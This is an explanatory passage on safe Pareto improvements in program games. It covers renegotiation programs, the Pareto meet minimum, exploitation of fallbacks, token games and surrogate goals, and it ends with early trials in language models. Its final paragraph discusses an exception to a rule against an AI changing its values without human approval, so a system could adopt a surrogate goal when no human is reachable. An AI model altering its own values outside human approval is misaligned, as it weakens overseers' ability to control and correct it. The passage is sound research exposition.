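DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use the programs themselves to soften a collision. Each owner starts with a default program, which makes whatever demands the owner likes, and wraps a renegotiation step around it:

```
Renegotiation program, given the other program:
    if the other program also renegotiates:
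        find the default outcome, in which the two
        default programs play against each other
        if both programs would replace it with
        the same improvement:
            play this player's part of the improvement
        else:
            play this player's part of the default outcome
    else:
        run the default program against the other program
```

An improvement has to leave both players at least as well off as the default outcome. If the default is already efficient, the players have nothing to renegotiate.

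Suppose both owners demand 4.2 and punish refusal by attacking, so their default programs collide at −4,−4. The renegotiation steps then determine the result:

| Row would replace −4,−4 with | Column would replace −4,−4 with | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 3 | −4, −4 |
| 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | −4, −4 |

DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium, a weaker assumption than Nash equilibrium. Each owner submits the best program given their beliefs about the other's program, but those beliefs may be wrong. For example, both owners might make hard demands because each thinks the other will probably give way.

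Even so, each owner has an individual reason to add the renegotiation step. There are three cases:

1. **The other program doesn't renegotiate.** The default program runs as before. If the other program doesn't respond differently to the added step, the payoffs are unchanged.
2. **Both renegotiate but propose different improvements.** Both play the default outcome, so again nothing changes.
3. **Both propose the same improvement.** Neither player is worse off, and at least one usually gains.

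The step therefore never lowers its owner's expected payoff. But an owner who expects no gain has no reason to add it, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent owners choose to renegotiate.

The first case assumes certainty that renegotiation won't be punished. The paper considers it implausible that a program would treat an opponent worse for renegotiating if the opponent treats that program no differently. But an exact-match program does this, because adding the renegotiation step changes the opponent's source code. To avoid punishing renegotiation, the program would have to ignore that step when comparing the code.

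### Accepting a range of outcomes

In the last row of the table, both owners prefer either proposal to −4,−4, but they get neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting among safe Pareto improvements. It is another bargaining problem, and renegotiation was supposed to reduce the losses from such problems.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' second program reduces the problem by proposing a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. For example, Row might accept any improvement on −4,−4 that gives Column no more than a certain amount, and Column might set a similar limit for Row:

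| Most that Row lets Column have | Most that Column lets Row have | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3, 3 |
| 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.2, 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 3, 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The owners no longer need to name the same outcome. Even if each insists on the split that favours them most, they can still agree on something better than mutual attack.

The programs need a shared rule for choosing from the overlap when it contains several efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on this rule to agreeing on a programming language. They argue that it isn't another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes the rule can get the same result as under a different one by changing which outcomes they accept.

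### The Pareto meet minimum

This guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following earlier work by the economist Matthew Rabin.

In the running game, with or without attacks, the efficient outcomes range from 5,0 through 3,3 to 0,5. Each player's lowest payoff among these outcomes is 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is 0,0. Each player gets 4 more from this than from mutual attack, but less than from mutual defection. Without the attack action, this bound is useless because colliding demands already lead to 1,1.

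The bound helps more in DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, where two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot gives the owners 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. The lowest efficient payoff is 1 for each owner, so the bound guarantees them at least as much as the third slot.

To secure the bound, each program accepts more outcomes than it otherwise would. If the result would otherwise be −4,−4, Row's program also accepts every outcome that gives Column exactly 0 and Row at least 0. Column's program also accepts every outcome that gives Row exactly 0 and Column at least 0. The two added sets overlap at 0,0, so each owner gets at least 0.

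Row risks little by adding these outcomes, because none gives Column a higher payoff than Row's favourite outcome, 5,0. If Row also offered 3,3, a Column program that would have accepted 5,0 might hold out for 3,3 instead.

The outcomes a program adds must also depend on the opponent's program. Suppose that, without any additions, Row would get 2 and Column −1 against some program. If Row's program always added 0,0, the selection rule might choose it, and Row would get 0 instead of 2. Against this opponent, Row's program therefore adds only outcomes that give Column 0 and Row at least 2.

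DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that owners can always replace their programs with versions that guarantee the bound, without lowering the payoff that either expects. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- The owners commit independently, and their programs can read each other, always halt and recognise each other's renegotiation steps.
- Owners are certain that others won't punish them for renegotiating, or for adding the outcomes described above. Others may respond only by adding some of the same outcomes.
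- If the overlap grows to include outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have chosen, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
- Owners include these extra outcomes when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff.

The bound depends on whether anyone profits from causing harm, not on how bad a collision is. If mutual attack gave each player −100, these programs would still guarantee 0. But if attacking gave Row 6 and Column −3, that outcome would be efficient, because any alternative would give Row less, so Column's guarantee would fall to −3.

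### Why the guarantee stops there

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that two programs able to agree on 0,0 might still not go on to 3,3, because each owner may expect the other to concede almost everything.

Suppose Row's owner thinks Column's program will most likely let Row have up to 4.9 and might let Row have 5. The efficient outcome that gives Row 4.9 gives Column 0.15, so Row's program lets Column have at most 0.15. A lower limit could lose Row a deal worth 4.9, and a higher one would gain Row nothing. If Column's owner believes the same about Row's program, the programs agree on 0.15 each.

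Making these beliefs more extreme can bring the result arbitrarily close to (0, 0). The bound is therefore tight, meaning that no higher payoffs can be guaranteed under the same assumptions. Further rounds of renegotiation don't solve the problem, even if every round must improve both payoffs, because each player can make tiny concessions each time while expecting a large one from the other in the last round.

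### Softer failures and bolder demands

A player who expects a collision to be less costly may take more risks. Take the earlier example in which the owners choose at random between two exact-match texts for the lopsided split. If renegotiation raises the payoffs from a mismatch from −4,−4 to 0,0, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| | Mismatch gives −4 each | Mismatch gives 0 each |
|---|---|---|
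| Each owner picks the text in their own favour | 61% of the time | 78% of the time |
| The texts fail to match | 53% of the time | 65% of the time |
| Each owner's average payoff | −0.82 | 0.93 |

Both owners become bolder and collide more often, but they still gain because they lose much less in each collision. They may not gain if one side doesn't renegotiate. Suppose Row's owner picks the bolder text 78% of the time, hoping to renegotiate, but Column's program doesn't allow it and Column's owner still picks the bolder text 61% of the time. Mismatches still give each side −4, and Column's average payoff falls from −0.82 to −1.32.

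The definition of a safe Pareto improvement doesn't rule this out, because it compares each pair of original programs only with the changed versions of those same programs. It doesn't cover bolder programs that the owners might choose because the change is available.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this problem and expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two ways to make this precise:

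- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not the other side renegotiates, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that renegotiation was impossible. Such an agent satisfies the first condition but not the second. Whether agents need to satisfy the second is an open question.

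Another solution is to soften every outcome in proportion. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, do this with token games, in which players choose between symbols after committing to what each combination of symbols will make them do. In their version of Chicken, the players can also pay each other:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
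|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so no one is worse off in any row. Because the incentives keep their proportions, daring is worthwhile in both games only if the other player dares less than one time in six. To keep a clash unattractive enough, the players commit to a lottery in which they still crash with probability 5/12 if both choose "dare".

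Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that letting players destroy some of their own payoff can allow further safe Pareto improvements, because it helps them keep their payoffs in the right proportions. When players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, safe Pareto improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In experiments on randomly generated games, the new methods worked much more often than earlier ones and brought larger gains. Payments between players helped most.

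### When the other side doesn't play along

The collision at −4,−4 still happens if only Row's program renegotiates, or if both programs do but neither recognises the other's method. In the first case, Row loses nothing by offering, provided that Column's program doesn't punish the offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the second case to future work, along with cases where programs can't read each other precisely.

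A more serious problem is that an opponent could take advantage of the offer. Suppose Column's program would have let Row get 4.2 because its owner feared getting −4. If Row's program now offers 0,0 as a fallback, Column's owner risks much less by refusing to let Row have more than 3. Row might then get 0 instead of 4.2. Assuming that Column won't respond this way ignores much of the difficulty.

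The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three authors worked, now says that the second program needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The proposed remedy is to offer the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain harder because of it. Column would then have no reason to hold out for more, because it would lose the fallback.

To apply this condition, Row's program has to work out how Column's would have behaved without the offer. Programs that can read each other's code might manage this, but it is much harder than comparing two texts. The Center also notes that an agent might set its demands using cruder information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The Center is investigating whether surrogate goals could make such precise checks unnecessary, since the other side might only have to verify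 that an agent's goal had changed.

The assumption that owners commit independently matters too. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that each agent must either believe that its own commitment is almost no evidence of what others will commit to, or ignore any such evidence. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but says this needs more careful checking.

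### Threats that succeed

Renegotiation doesn't help a player who gives in to a threat. When the threat of attack gives Row 5 and Column 0, the outcome is already efficient, so the programs don't renegotiate it, and Column gets exactly the Pareto meet minimum. A surrogate goal doesn't help either, because the agent still makes the concession and the goal changes only the threat, which isn't carried out.

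The programs can improve a settlement that harms both owners. In one of the earlier equilibria, Row attacked 90% of the time and the owners' payoffs averaged −0.4 and −2.7. If both programs renegotiated under the assumptions above, each owner would get at least 0.

The fallback can also weaken the most extreme threats. If Row demands 5 for itself and 0 for Column, and the programs renegotiate to 0,0 when Column refuses, Column gets 0 either way. But Row can restore Column's incentive to accept by demanding slightly less. If Row demands 4.2 and leaves Column 1.2, Column gains 1.2 by accepting. The fallback therefore limits the damage from failed extortion but does not prevent extortion.

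### Extensions and early trials

Other recent work looks for commitments that are easier to make. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can check only after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to someone choosing which game others will play. The chooser can sometimes show that one game is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players reach in either.

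Researchers have also begun to give surrogate goals to language models. The simplest method in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is a prompt that explains the idea and tells the model to adopt a particular surrogate goal. The prompt includes examples to help the model distinguish threats against the surrogate goal from ordinary threats and from situations that involve no threat, but it has no complete examples of the desired behaviour.

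The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run these tests and roughly what should count as a clear failure. So far, the Center has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the underlying concepts, even when given substantial background material, but it calls this evidence anecdotal.

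Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. The Center's example is a rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is meant to keep the system under control, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if no human could be reached. The Center suggests an exception for that case, which would require the system to distinguish adopting a surrogate goal from making any other change to its values.
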